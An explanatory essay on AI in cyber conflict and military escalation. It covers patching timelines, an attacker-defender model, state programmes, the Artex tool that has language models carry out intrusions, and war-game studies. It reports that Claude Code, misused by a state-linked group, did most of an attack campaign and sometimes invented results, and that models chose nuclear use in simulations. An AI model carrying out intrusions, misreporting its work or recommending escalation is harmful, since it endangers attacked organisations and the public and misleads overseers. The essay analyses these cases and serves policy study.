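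## How AI changes attack and defence in cyber conflict

A cyber operation is an action by a state or group to spy on, disrupt or damage computer systems. The tools used spread more easily than drones, because copying a program takes seconds and needs no factory. Many operations depend on mistakes in software, which AI models have become good at both finding and repairing. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on how fast organisations install the repairs.

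### From a flaw to a patch

A software flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner did not intend, such as reveal a list of passwords. People find flaws by reading the code or by feeding the program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. A crash alone is rarely much use to an attacker, who still has to turn the flaw behind it into an exploit, a method that reliably gives access or control. A flaw the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

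Researchers who want a software flaw fixed usually tell the maker privately and wait before publishing. Google's Project Zero team, for example, gives makers 90 days to release a patch, which is corrected code. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Machines without the patch are then easier to attack than before.

Attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws in software, so tools that find them, like those from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, can serve either side. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* summarises guidance on this problem from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The same models that help defenders test their software can also leave them less time to respond to an attack.

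An attacker may need only one flaw, and most of the steps after finding it happen on a computer. For every flaw, a defender such as a hospital has to check that the patch doesn't break its scanners and then find a time to restart them. AI does little to shorten the wait for a maintenance slot.

### A timeline with slow and fast patching

Suppose that attackers and the maker of a program start searching it on the same day with equally good tools.

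| | Both sides find a flaw | Attack works | Maker releases patch | Users install patch | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Day 100 | Day 130 | Day 140 | Day 200 | 70 |
| AI finds and exploits flaws, people patch them | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 45 | Day 105 | 99 |
| AI also writes, tests and installs patches | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 6 | Day 7 | 1 |

With slow patching by people, AI lengthens the exposure from 70 days to 99. It has a larger effect on how often flaws are found. If the searches continue at the same pace, a new flaw turns up every 5 days instead of every 100. The average number of flaws open to attack at any moment is the number found per day multiplied by the days each stays open. This average rises from 0.7 to about 20 when people do the patching, and falls to 0.2 when patching is automatic.

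A program has a limited number of flaws, so the number of newly found flaws should eventually fall unless new code adds more. Defenders who get through this period could end up safer than they were before AI. The last row is optimistic, though, because Zhang and colleagues found in the AI Cyber Challenge that automated patches can pass every test and still be wrong.

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received patches for more than a thousand flaws in October 2026 alone (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates (The Record, *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*). In a new test by the AI Security Institute, a British government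 body that evaluates AI models, two models broke through the institute's hardest practice network, which contained no planted flaws. The NCSC responded on 1 December by advising organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

### The Adversarial Discount

The timeline leaves out how each side reacts to the other's investment. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker and a defender who each choose how much AI to use. The probability that the attacker gets in is

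*q* = *q*₀*h*(*a*) / [*q*₀*h*(*a*) + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + δ(*a*)*ds*)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- *a* and *d* are the amounts of AI that the attacker and the defender use.
- *q*₀ is the probability of a breach when neither side uses any.
- *h*(*a*) is how much AI strengthens the attack. It starts at 1 and rises ever more slowly.
- δ(*a*) is how effective each unit of defensive AI is. It falls as the attacker uses more AI, because the attacker works on evading whatever defences are in place. Bono calls this loss the adversarial discount.
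- *s* is how much useful information the defender gets from its own systems.

Bono then defines a ratio, *R*. Its numerator is how much a little more attacking AI raises the probability of a breach, and its denominator is how much a little more defensive AI lowers it:

*R* = *h*′(*a*)(1 + δ(*a*)*ds*) / [*h*(*a*)δ(*a*)*s*] + |δ′(*a*)|*d* / δ(*a*)

The mark ′ means a rate of change. The defender's next unit of AI has the larger effect when *R* is below 1, and the attacker's does when *R* is above 1.

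Both terms grow with *d*, so the defender's spending raises *R*. The first term grows because each unit of defence adds less protection than the one before. The second term is what the attacker gains by making existing defences less effective. It is zero if the defender has bought nothing, since there is nothing to evade, and it doubles when the defender doubles its AI.

For example, if *q*₀ is 20 per cent, *s* = 1, *h*(*a*) = √(1 + *a*), δ(*a*) = 1/(1 + *a*) and the attacker uses 3 units of AI, the formula reduces to *R* = 0.5 + 0.375*d*.

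| Defender's AI (*d*) | Probability of a breach | Effect of more attacking AI, per unit | Effect of more defensive AI, per unit | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | +2.8 points | −5.6 points | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | +3.9 points | −3.1 points | 1.25 |
| 4 | 20% | +4.0 points | −2.0 points | 2 |

Defence still works in this example, since the defender's four units of AI cut the probability of a breach from 33 to 20 per cent. But they also give the attacker more reason to add AI. If the attacker responds by going from 3 units to 8, the probability rises to 34 per cent, slightly higher than before the defender paid for the four units. Without them, an attacker with 8 units would have a 43 per cent chance of a breach.

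In Bono's model, the two sides' investments settle at a fixed level under fairly mild conditions, unlike those in the unstable version of Richardson's arms race. That level can still be expensive for both sides. The model cannot show who is ahead today, because *R* compares units of AI rather than dollars and nobody has measured *h* or δ for real attackers and defenders.

Bono's main result concerns organisations that can be attacked in many places, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. Suppose an organisation has ten such places and its analysts must divide their attention among them. In the example above, *R* for a single target is 0.5 at the start of the contest, before either side uses AI. With ten targets, *R* rises to 5 if a warning in one place reveals nothing about the others. It is 0.91 if warnings are half as useful elsewhere, and stays at 0.5 if they are fully useful everywhere.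 A defender can therefore gain more from connecting the information it already has than from buying another detection program.

### American, Chinese and British programmes

The Pentagon requested $15.1 billion for "cyberspace activities" in fiscal 2026, which covers both protecting its own networks and attacking others. Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations, requested only $5 million for a new AI project, but the 2025 reconciliation law provided $250 million for the command's AI work. The law also provided $1 billion for offensive cyber operations in the Pacific.

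Anthropic used private money to develop its restricted Mythos model, the most discussed American tool. The Decoder summarises a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, was using Mythos in offensive operations against China and Iran. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026) adds that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA, but treats the model's use in offensive missions as unconfirmed. The Financial Times report relied on anonymous sources, and no official has publicly confirmed that the NSA has tried Mythos on a protected foreign network.

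There is better evidence that the United States has tested Mythos on its own networks. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites an official who said the model found flaws in highly secure American systems within hours. The official cautioned that this did not mean Mythos could exploit the flaws in that time. Senator Mark Warner had gone further, saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems". He attributed this to the head of the NSA, and the agency declined to comment.

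The NSA's access to the tool has also been unreliable. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Pentagon exempted the agency from a ban on Anthropic's products that followed a dispute over military use, but that parts of the agency lost access to the newer Mythos 5 in June. A state that buys a cyber capability from a private company can lose it through a policy decision unrelated to how well it works.

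China publishes no cyber budget. Its military has had a separate Cyberspace Force since 2024, and the Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, hires private contractors. American prosecutors alleged in 2025 that one of them, i-Soon, charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code software to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, though it sometimes invented results. If Anthropic identified the group correctly, China benefited from an American model without paying for the research behind it.

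The National Cyber Force, a partnership between GCHQ and the armed forces, carries out Britain's offensive cyber operations. Press reports in 2021 put planned spending on it at about £5 billion by 2030. Public commitments to AI in this field are much smaller. For example, the government gave a new AI security laboratory £8.22 million in 2024. Futurescot describes a National Cyber Security Centre plan for "red" AI agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that detect and contain attacks as they happen.

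### Criminals and states in late 2026

Many of the attacks reported in autumn 2026 used Artex, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools and lets it carry out an intrusion step by step. A Chinese cybersecurity engineer published it in August. He denied responsibility for its misuse and later removed it, but others had already copied it. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels open to the internet.

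The FBI says that both criminals and states use Artex, but its public examples are easier to connect to crime. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces the bureau's November alert, which describes financially motivated attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which attackers took personal information about some 67,000 people. In another case, intruders compromised customers of a cloud backup service and tried to sign in to more than 2,250 connected accounts, but the FBI gave no motive. Attackers also reportedly used Artex in an October intrusion at the European Commission. The choice of target does not prove that a state was responsible, since criminals also sell government data.

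On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It found that AI let attackers work faster, more persistently and at lower cost. It also found that they exploited no new weaknesses and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, notes that current tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect. An NCSC technology chief still expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on autonomous defences.

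Three weeks earlier, British officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of newly discovered flaws. Both observations can be right, because attackers may be using AI on old weaknesses that organisations never fixed, and some AI-assisted attacks may replace ones that people would otherwise have done by hand. The NCSC published no count showing how much the total number of attacks has grown.

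On 5 December the FBI issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. American agencies now use "Super Intelligence" as a term for AI, so it does not mean that the attackers have systems more capable than people. The warning gives no breakdown between states and criminals. *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) describes a 90-day FBI effort to help organisations defend themselves.

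Several large outages hit American banks, Microsoft services and air traffic in mid-November, just as the FBI published its first alert. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking the outages to Artex. Mistaking an outage for an attack matters more when the suspect is a rival state, because a government may respond to an attack that never happened.

Artex also makes the autumn's attacks weaker evidence about an arms race. One engineer released it for free, and it works with cheap models that anyone can download, so a treaty that halved every military cyber budget would not have stopped the attacks on South Korean banks.

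### Weaknesses in cryptography

Programmers can patch a mistake in code, but users have to replace an encryption method if its mathematics is weak. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing the abilities of unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies named no algorithm, withheld their methods and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

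The weaknesses do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and resists attack by future quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their systems to these standards over several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Hospitals and local governments have fewer engineers and may take much longer.

The US government had referred to the discoveries three days earlier, in two notices that seemed to disagree. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three agencies jointly reported no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA separately warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both could be true if the main danger is to information that must stay secret for a long time, since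 a spy agency can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once it can. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the mixed messages unsettled financial markets before officials and the companies coordinated their statements.

The companies avoid telling attackers where to look by withholding the names of the algorithms, but this also leaves users unable to decide which systems to replace first. The secrecy may not protect anyone for long. The weaknesses have always existed, so a foreign agency may already know of them, and a laboratory abroad with a similar model could repeat the search.

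### Why governments keep flaws secret

A government that finds a software flaw can report it, which protects everyone who uses the software. It can also keep the flaw secret so its spies can use it, which leaves its own citizens exposed along with its rivals. Keeping it is tempting because the agency arguing for secrecy gets valuable intelligence, while the risk is spread over millions of people who don't know about it.

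The best-known failure involved EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the NSA reportedly used for more than five years. After hackers stole it, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. The hackers published the exploit in April, and in May attackers used it to disable computers in about 150 countries, including many in English hospitals. The United States and Britain later attributed the attack to North Korea. The patch had been available for two months, so much of the damage was also due to slow installation.

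In the United States, agencies decide such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process:

1. An agency that finds an unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA.
2. The secretariat informs other departments, including Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security, which have five working days to agree or object to the agency's proposal.
3. If they cannot settle a disagreement, an interagency board votes on whether to tell the maker.
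4. The board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret every year.

The rules require officials to consider how widely people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it and how useful it is for intelligence. They allow exceptions, for example when an agreement with a foreign partner forbids disclosure. The government disclosed 39 flaws under the process in fiscal 2023 but did not reveal how many it kept secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the process usually favours defence. Britain has a similar process, in which disclosure is the default.

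Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them, often before a patch exists. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington institute, found in 2023 that these reports also reached organisations connected to the Ministry of State Security.

AI weakens the case for keeping software flaws secret by making it more likely that someone else will find them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of more than 200 zero-day exploits, estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a stockpile each year. At that rate, a flaw has a 75 per cent chance of staying secret for five years. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50 per cent, the chance would fall to 3 per cent. An agency that expects others to find a flaw soon gives up less by reporting it, but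 also has a reason to use it quickly.

The number of discoveries is a more practical problem. A committee can debate a few dozen flaws a year, but not the thousand that the Linux project patched in one month. Another problem is that the process covers flaws that the government holds, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI found flaws themselves and then consulted officials "on what to disclose and when". Private companies now share a decision that intelligence agencies used to make largely on their own.

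### Whether public money should favour defence

The case for favouring defence is partly that a patch protects everyone who installs it. Bono argues, without a formal proof, that organisations left to themselves will spend too much on private protection, some of which only diverts attackers to other organisations, and too little on sharing warnings, because most of the benefit goes to others. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that large companies use, and they have even less money to deal with a large number of flaws. Offensive tools can also leak, as EternalBlue did, and a state's enemies can then use the tools it paid for.

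Supporters of offensive funding reply that companies already spend heavily on their own defence, while only governments can lawfully pay for attacks on foreign networks. Intelligence from those networks can reveal an attack being prepared, and people who know how to break into systems are often the best at protecting them. A state that reported every software flaw it found would also protect its rivals, who might continue to keep the flaws they find secret.

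These points justify some offensive spending, but they do not show that the present balance is right. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting $495 million from the next year's budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps civilian organisations defend themselves. The reconciliation law passed that summer provided $1 billion for offensive operations in the Pacific. The comparison is inexact because the cut was only a proposal, while the $1 billion was approved. Still, if AI has made software flaws as plentiful as the Linux figures suggest, an extra dollar would probably do more for maintainers of shared software and for hospitals that cannot patch quickly than for an agency that already knows of more flaws than it can use.

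Governments also affect defence by deciding who may use the best models. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited version of Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. According to the Associated Press, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives asked the government to lift the order, arguing that the models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, the order did little to stop attackers, who could use other models. Defenders could switch too, but they would lose time while the number of unpatched flaws kept growing.

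## How faster weapons and cyber operations can lead to war

No public evidence shows that an autonomous weapon or a cyber operation has started a war between major powers, so nobody can measure how much AI adds to the risk. Researchers instead rely on analyses of how a crisis could escalate, statistics on older arms races, and simulations in which language models play national leaders. Escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, can be deliberate or accidental, and a safeguard against one kind may do nothing to prevent the other.

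### Less time to check a warning

When radar appears to show incoming missiles, officers have to check that the attack is real, brief the country's leader and pass on any order before the missiles land. If a rival can find targets and launch sooner, the officers have less time, and the check is the easiest step to cut.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system misread sunlight reflected from clouds as five American missiles and rated the warning highly reliable. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. A program built to forward every high-confidence warning would have forwarded the false warning.

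A false warning is most dangerous when leaders believe they will lose the chance to respond if they wait. A country with missile submarines at sea can absorb an attack and respond hours later, so its leaders can wait for a second sensor that works on a different principle. AI could also give leaders more time. If missiles take 30 minutes to arrive, software that cuts the analysis from ten minutes to two leaves eight more minutes for the decision, unless commanders use the saved time to fire earlier.

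### Automated systems that react to each other

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 5 per cent in a few minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. Regulators found that one fund's program had been selling futures contracts worth $4.1 billion at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Prices began to recover after an exchange's computer stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds.

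Scharre calls the military equivalent of a stock market flash crash a "flash war". For example, one state's drones might be programmed to jam any radar that tracks them, while another state's air defences are programmed to treat jamming as an attack and fire. The surviving drones would then fire back. Every program would have followed its rules, and commanders on both sides would learn about the fight only after it was over.

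The stock market analogy is limited because an exchange could stop all buyers and sellers at once, and no such body stands between two armies. Exchanges also cancelled the most absurd trades afterwards, which is impossible with a missile strike. Other differences make runaway escalation less likely in war, because drones have to travel before they can fight, they run out of ammunition, and a government that has lost ten of them can still decide to do nothing. The analogy fits cyber conflict better because programs can exchange thousands of actions per second.

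This kind of escalation requires both sides to have systems that are in contact with each other and are allowed to use force without human approval. Either state can reduce the danger on its own by keeping its armed drones away from the other's, limiting how many shots its drones may fire, or requiring a person to approve any retaliation.

### Fear of losing the ability to strike back

AI could help a state find its rival's nuclear weapons by searching satellite images for mobile missile launchers or picking out a submarine's faint sound from ocean noise. Cyber operations could cut the links that carry a launch order. A government that fears losing its weapons this way may give junior commanders authority to fire, or plan to launch as soon as it receives warning of an attack. Both responses make an accidental launch more likely, and the rival may take them for preparations to attack first.

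Disarming a nuclear power is still very hard. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.6 per cent. Even at 99 per cent for each launcher, it is only 37 per cent. But the owner may still fear a disarming strike, because it does not know how good its rival's software is and because one broken communications network could disable many launchers together. Decoys, frequent movement of launchers and backup communications links help to reassure the owner.

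In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These pledges concern the final decision, and a leader who keeps sole authority to launch may still rely on software for the warning, the assessment of the enemy and the list of options.

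### Spying mistaken for preparation to attack

An intruder who can read a military network's files can often damage the network too. A defender who discovers the intrusion therefore can't be sure whether a rival is gathering intelligence or preparing to disable the network at the start of a war. The ambiguity is worst in systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, such as some early-warning satellites. An operation against one of these systems could look like the first step of a nuclear attack even if it was meant to help win a conventional battle.

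In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders broke into unclassified Pentagon computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but investigators had time to trace the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. An AI agent that spreads through a network in minutes might leave less time to identify who launched it. It might also go further than those people intended.

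Such a mistake can cause a war only if the defender finds the intruder during a crisis, in a system it needs for fighting, and responds before it knows who is responsible. Backup systems make it safer for the defender to wait, and a direct line between governments lets it ask about the intrusion. Experience so far is fairly reassuring, because governments have discovered many foreign intrusions and have mostly responded with criminal charges, sanctions and intrusions of their own.

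### Attacking before a rival gets too far ahead

A state may also start a war because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each now gets 50. If they fought today, A would have a 50 per cent chance of winning everything, and the war would cost each side 10, so A can expect 40 from fighting. Now suppose B may soon gain a lead in AI that would cut A's chance of winning to 20 per cent. A could then expect only 10 from fighting, so B could offer it as little as 10. With these numbers, A does better by attacking now if it thinks B's lead is more than 25 per cent likely.

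B would like to prevent the war by promising to keep giving A 45, but nobody could enforce that promise once B was stronger. The damage a war would do is a better safeguard. If each side would suffer 50 in damage from fighting, as it might in a nuclear war, A would expect to get nothing from attacking and should wait, however likely B is to take the lead.

Governments do sometimes attack to stop a rival from gaining a military lead. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964 but decided against it. An attack on an AI programme would make sense only if the rival's lead would be decisive and the attack could prevent it. Both are doubtful, because AI developers that fell behind have often caught up within months, and a laboratory can keep copies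 of a model in several places.

Fear of an imminent attack can also lead a state to start a war. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, summarises earlier research in which wars are more likely when attackers have the advantage, because even a state that wants nothing from its neighbour may attack out of fear. Cyber weapons and drone swarms could make war more likely in this way if they work best against an unprepared enemy.

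### Whether arms races precede wars

In the 1979 work that introduced his growth test for arms races, Michael Wallace reported that 23 of 28 serious disputes between major powers became wars when an arms race had come first, compared with 3 of 71 otherwise. Diehl criticised Wallace's coding and index in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983), and when he tried to replicate the result, the difference was small enough to be chance. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample compared the competing measures and sets of disputes and found a positive, statistically significant link between arms races and escalation whichever ones she used. The table includes one of her tests, which used Diehl's index.

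| Data | Disputes that became wars after an arms race | Disputes that became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, 1997 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data on strategic rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace's result was so strong partly because he counted each world war as many separate wars between pairs of countries. His index also multiplied the two states' growth rates, so a pair growing by 30 and 3 per cent scored about the same as a pair growing by 9.5 per cent each, although only the second looks like a race. The last row uses a provisional measure of military build-ups, but it agrees well with Sample's figures. Disputes after an arms race became wars about three times as often as other disputes, but roughly three-quarters of those after an arms race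 did not become wars. In the newer data, 90 per cent of the wars did not follow an arms race.

Most of these studies count only disputes that happened, which creates a selection problem. In a hypothetical example, 100 pairs of rivals have an arms race and 100 do not. The arms races frighten most of the first group into avoiding disputes, so that group has only 20 disputes, 5 of which become wars. The second group has 60 disputes, 6 of which become wars. A researcher who looks only at disputes would find that 25 per cent escalate after an arms race and 10 per cent without one, and might conclude that arms races cause wars, although the group with arms races had fewer wars.

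To address this selection problem, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, started from a list of rivalries and looked for arms races whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, which is evidence that the earlier results did not come from selection alone.

Reverse causation is harder to rule out. A government that expects a war will arm for it, so the expectation of war may be causing the build-up. A territorial dispute can also cause both the build-up and the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, argued that researchers still had to establish whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. Sample's later work found no such link among major powers after 1945, possibly because nuclear weapons had made war too destructive for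 them. These studies measure the growth of whole military budgets, so a race in AI software might not show up in them.

### Language models in simulated crises

In an early experiment of this kind, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models each play eight invented nations for 14 turns (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and a few runs ended with the use of nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have also escalated a lot in later experiments.

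In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight concessions. After one side took a nuclear step, even if only a threat, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

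All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases began with drastic choices by GPT-5.2, which a simulated accident then escalated to all-out war. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and six of eight with one, because it became far more aggressive shortly before the deadline. The deadlines came with different crisis stories, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

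The rules also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two sides' actions, and a side with enough territory won the game. A cautious player was therefore likely to lose, no matter how well it understood the danger. Real states, though, seldom gain territory just by making a bigger threat.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a scenario even more favourable to a launch, in which the model advises a nuclear power whose enemy cannot retaliate, and launching always wins. When that power was already winning without a launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40 per cent of runs in English but in none in Japanese. In a further test with an English prompt, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese.

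Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to choose between courses of action in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of answers. Threats were much more common, and the share of answers with either a threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. That share averaged 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States.

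GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 experiments, and its results depended heavily on what escalation could achieve.

| Experiment | What escalation achieves | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Territory | In 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Territory before time runs out | In every game |
| Touchent, in English | Certain victory without retaliation | In every run |
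| Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues | No fixed reward | In under 2% of answers |

The rows count different things, since a game contains many decisions and an answer contains only one. Even allowing for that, the gap is too large to treat any of these figures as a measure of the model's general willingness to use nuclear weapons.

*GT-HarmBench*, which covers more than war, uses 1,535 scenarios to put two copies of a model into games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The 15 models tested reached the best joint outcome in 61 per cent of cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, they ranged from 98 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus to 2 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast. They did better in Chicken, a model of brinkmanship in which two drivers head for each other and both lose badly if neither swerves. A trusted mediator improved results across the games by 31 percentage points. But in Chicken, crashes rose from 6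 to 26 per cent when the players could exchange messages and to 38 per cent with binding contracts, and models often drove straight on when they expected the other to swerve.

These experiments cannot predict how often an AI system would cause a real escalation, because armed forces give their systems different instructions and data, and a person usually makes the decision. The nuclear benchmark also has no human answers for comparison. In an earlier experiment, however, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

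The experiments are better evidence that the advice is unreliable. In the nuclear benchmark, a model asked the same crisis question five times gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once sees one confident answer and no sign that a second might be different. Repeating the question would reveal the problem, but an officer in a crisis may not have time to do so.

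### The case that strength in AI prevents war

Supporters of military AI argue that it makes war less likely by increasing an attacker's losses. If thousands of cheap drones could sink an invasion fleet, a government might never send one. Better surveillance could also expose preparations for an attack early enough for the defender to respond. These effects would counteract several of the dangers above, especially if the new weapons help defenders more than attackers and survive a first strike.

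Deterrence sometimes works, but it may be a costly way to prevent war. Benmelech and Monteiro found that even sharp increases in military spending bring "only modest gains in deterrence". Automation can make a threat more believable, because a leader who has handed over control cannot back down. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz that suggest this is true of nuclear threats. But the leader would also be unable to call off a mistaken response.

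In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argued that a state trying to dominate the world with superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control of the system, so its rivals would sabotage the project. They would first covertly spoil its training runs and, if that failed, attack its data centres. A state that expected this would not start the project. The strategy also includes making the United States more competitive and keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors, as Hatz explains.

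Barnett and Scher (2025) give the most detailed criticism here in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI. They think the arrangement could slow AI development but rate its risk of war as high. It is stable only if states can see and damage each other's projects. They probably can while training needs many thousands of chips, but more efficient methods could make a project easier to hide. Security would also have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies, and sabotage could provoke retaliation.

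Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that states can already sabotage each other's projects, so their proposal describes an existing situation and tries to make it safer. They recommend that governments agree in advance which acts of sabotage would follow which steps, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also suggest that rivals should act when AI systems take over AI research and begin to improve themselves rapidly. These proposals address some of the worry about escalation, but a rival would still have to recognise from outside that this was happening.

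A larger difficulty is that sabotage would have to be very reliable. If superintelligence were worth ten times what the project costs, a state would gain on average from trying unless its rivals could stop it more than 90 per cent of the time. Nuclear deterrence does not have this problem, because a few surviving missiles are enough to make an attack disastrous for the attacker. Sabotage may also only delay a project. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. It did not start a war, which supports the argument by Hendrycks and his co-authors, but Iran replaced the machines and later installed thousands more.

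## Conditions on funding and agreements between states

Governments can limit an AI programme, whether a rival's or their own, by milder means than sabotage. They can reduce the reward for getting ahead, raise the cost of inputs such as chips, change what rivals know about each other, or restrict how armed forces use the finished system. Most limits adopted so far restrict use, which can make a weapon safer but gives developers little reason to slow down.

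### Money with conditions attached

A legislature can reserve part of a programme's budget for safety. The best-known precedent is the Human Genome Project, whose American funding agencies set aside 3 to 5 per cent of their yearly budgets for research on its ethical, legal and social effects. This funding led to a large academic literature, but the researchers had no power to delay anything. The same share of the roughly $4 billion that Congress might give DAWG would be $120 million to $200 million. That would pay for many test flights, but setting the money aside would not oblige the Pentagon to wait for the results.

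Congress has more influence when it withholds purchase money until a product works. Soldiers who tested Microsoft's augmented-reality headset in 2022 reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Congress refused the Army's request for $400 million to buy up to 6,900 headsets the next year, and instead allowed $40 million for an improved version. A supplier that can expect a large order only after a successful test has a reason to get the product right. But this approach depends on honest testing, and in 2025 the Pentagon ordered deep cuts to its main weapons testing office.

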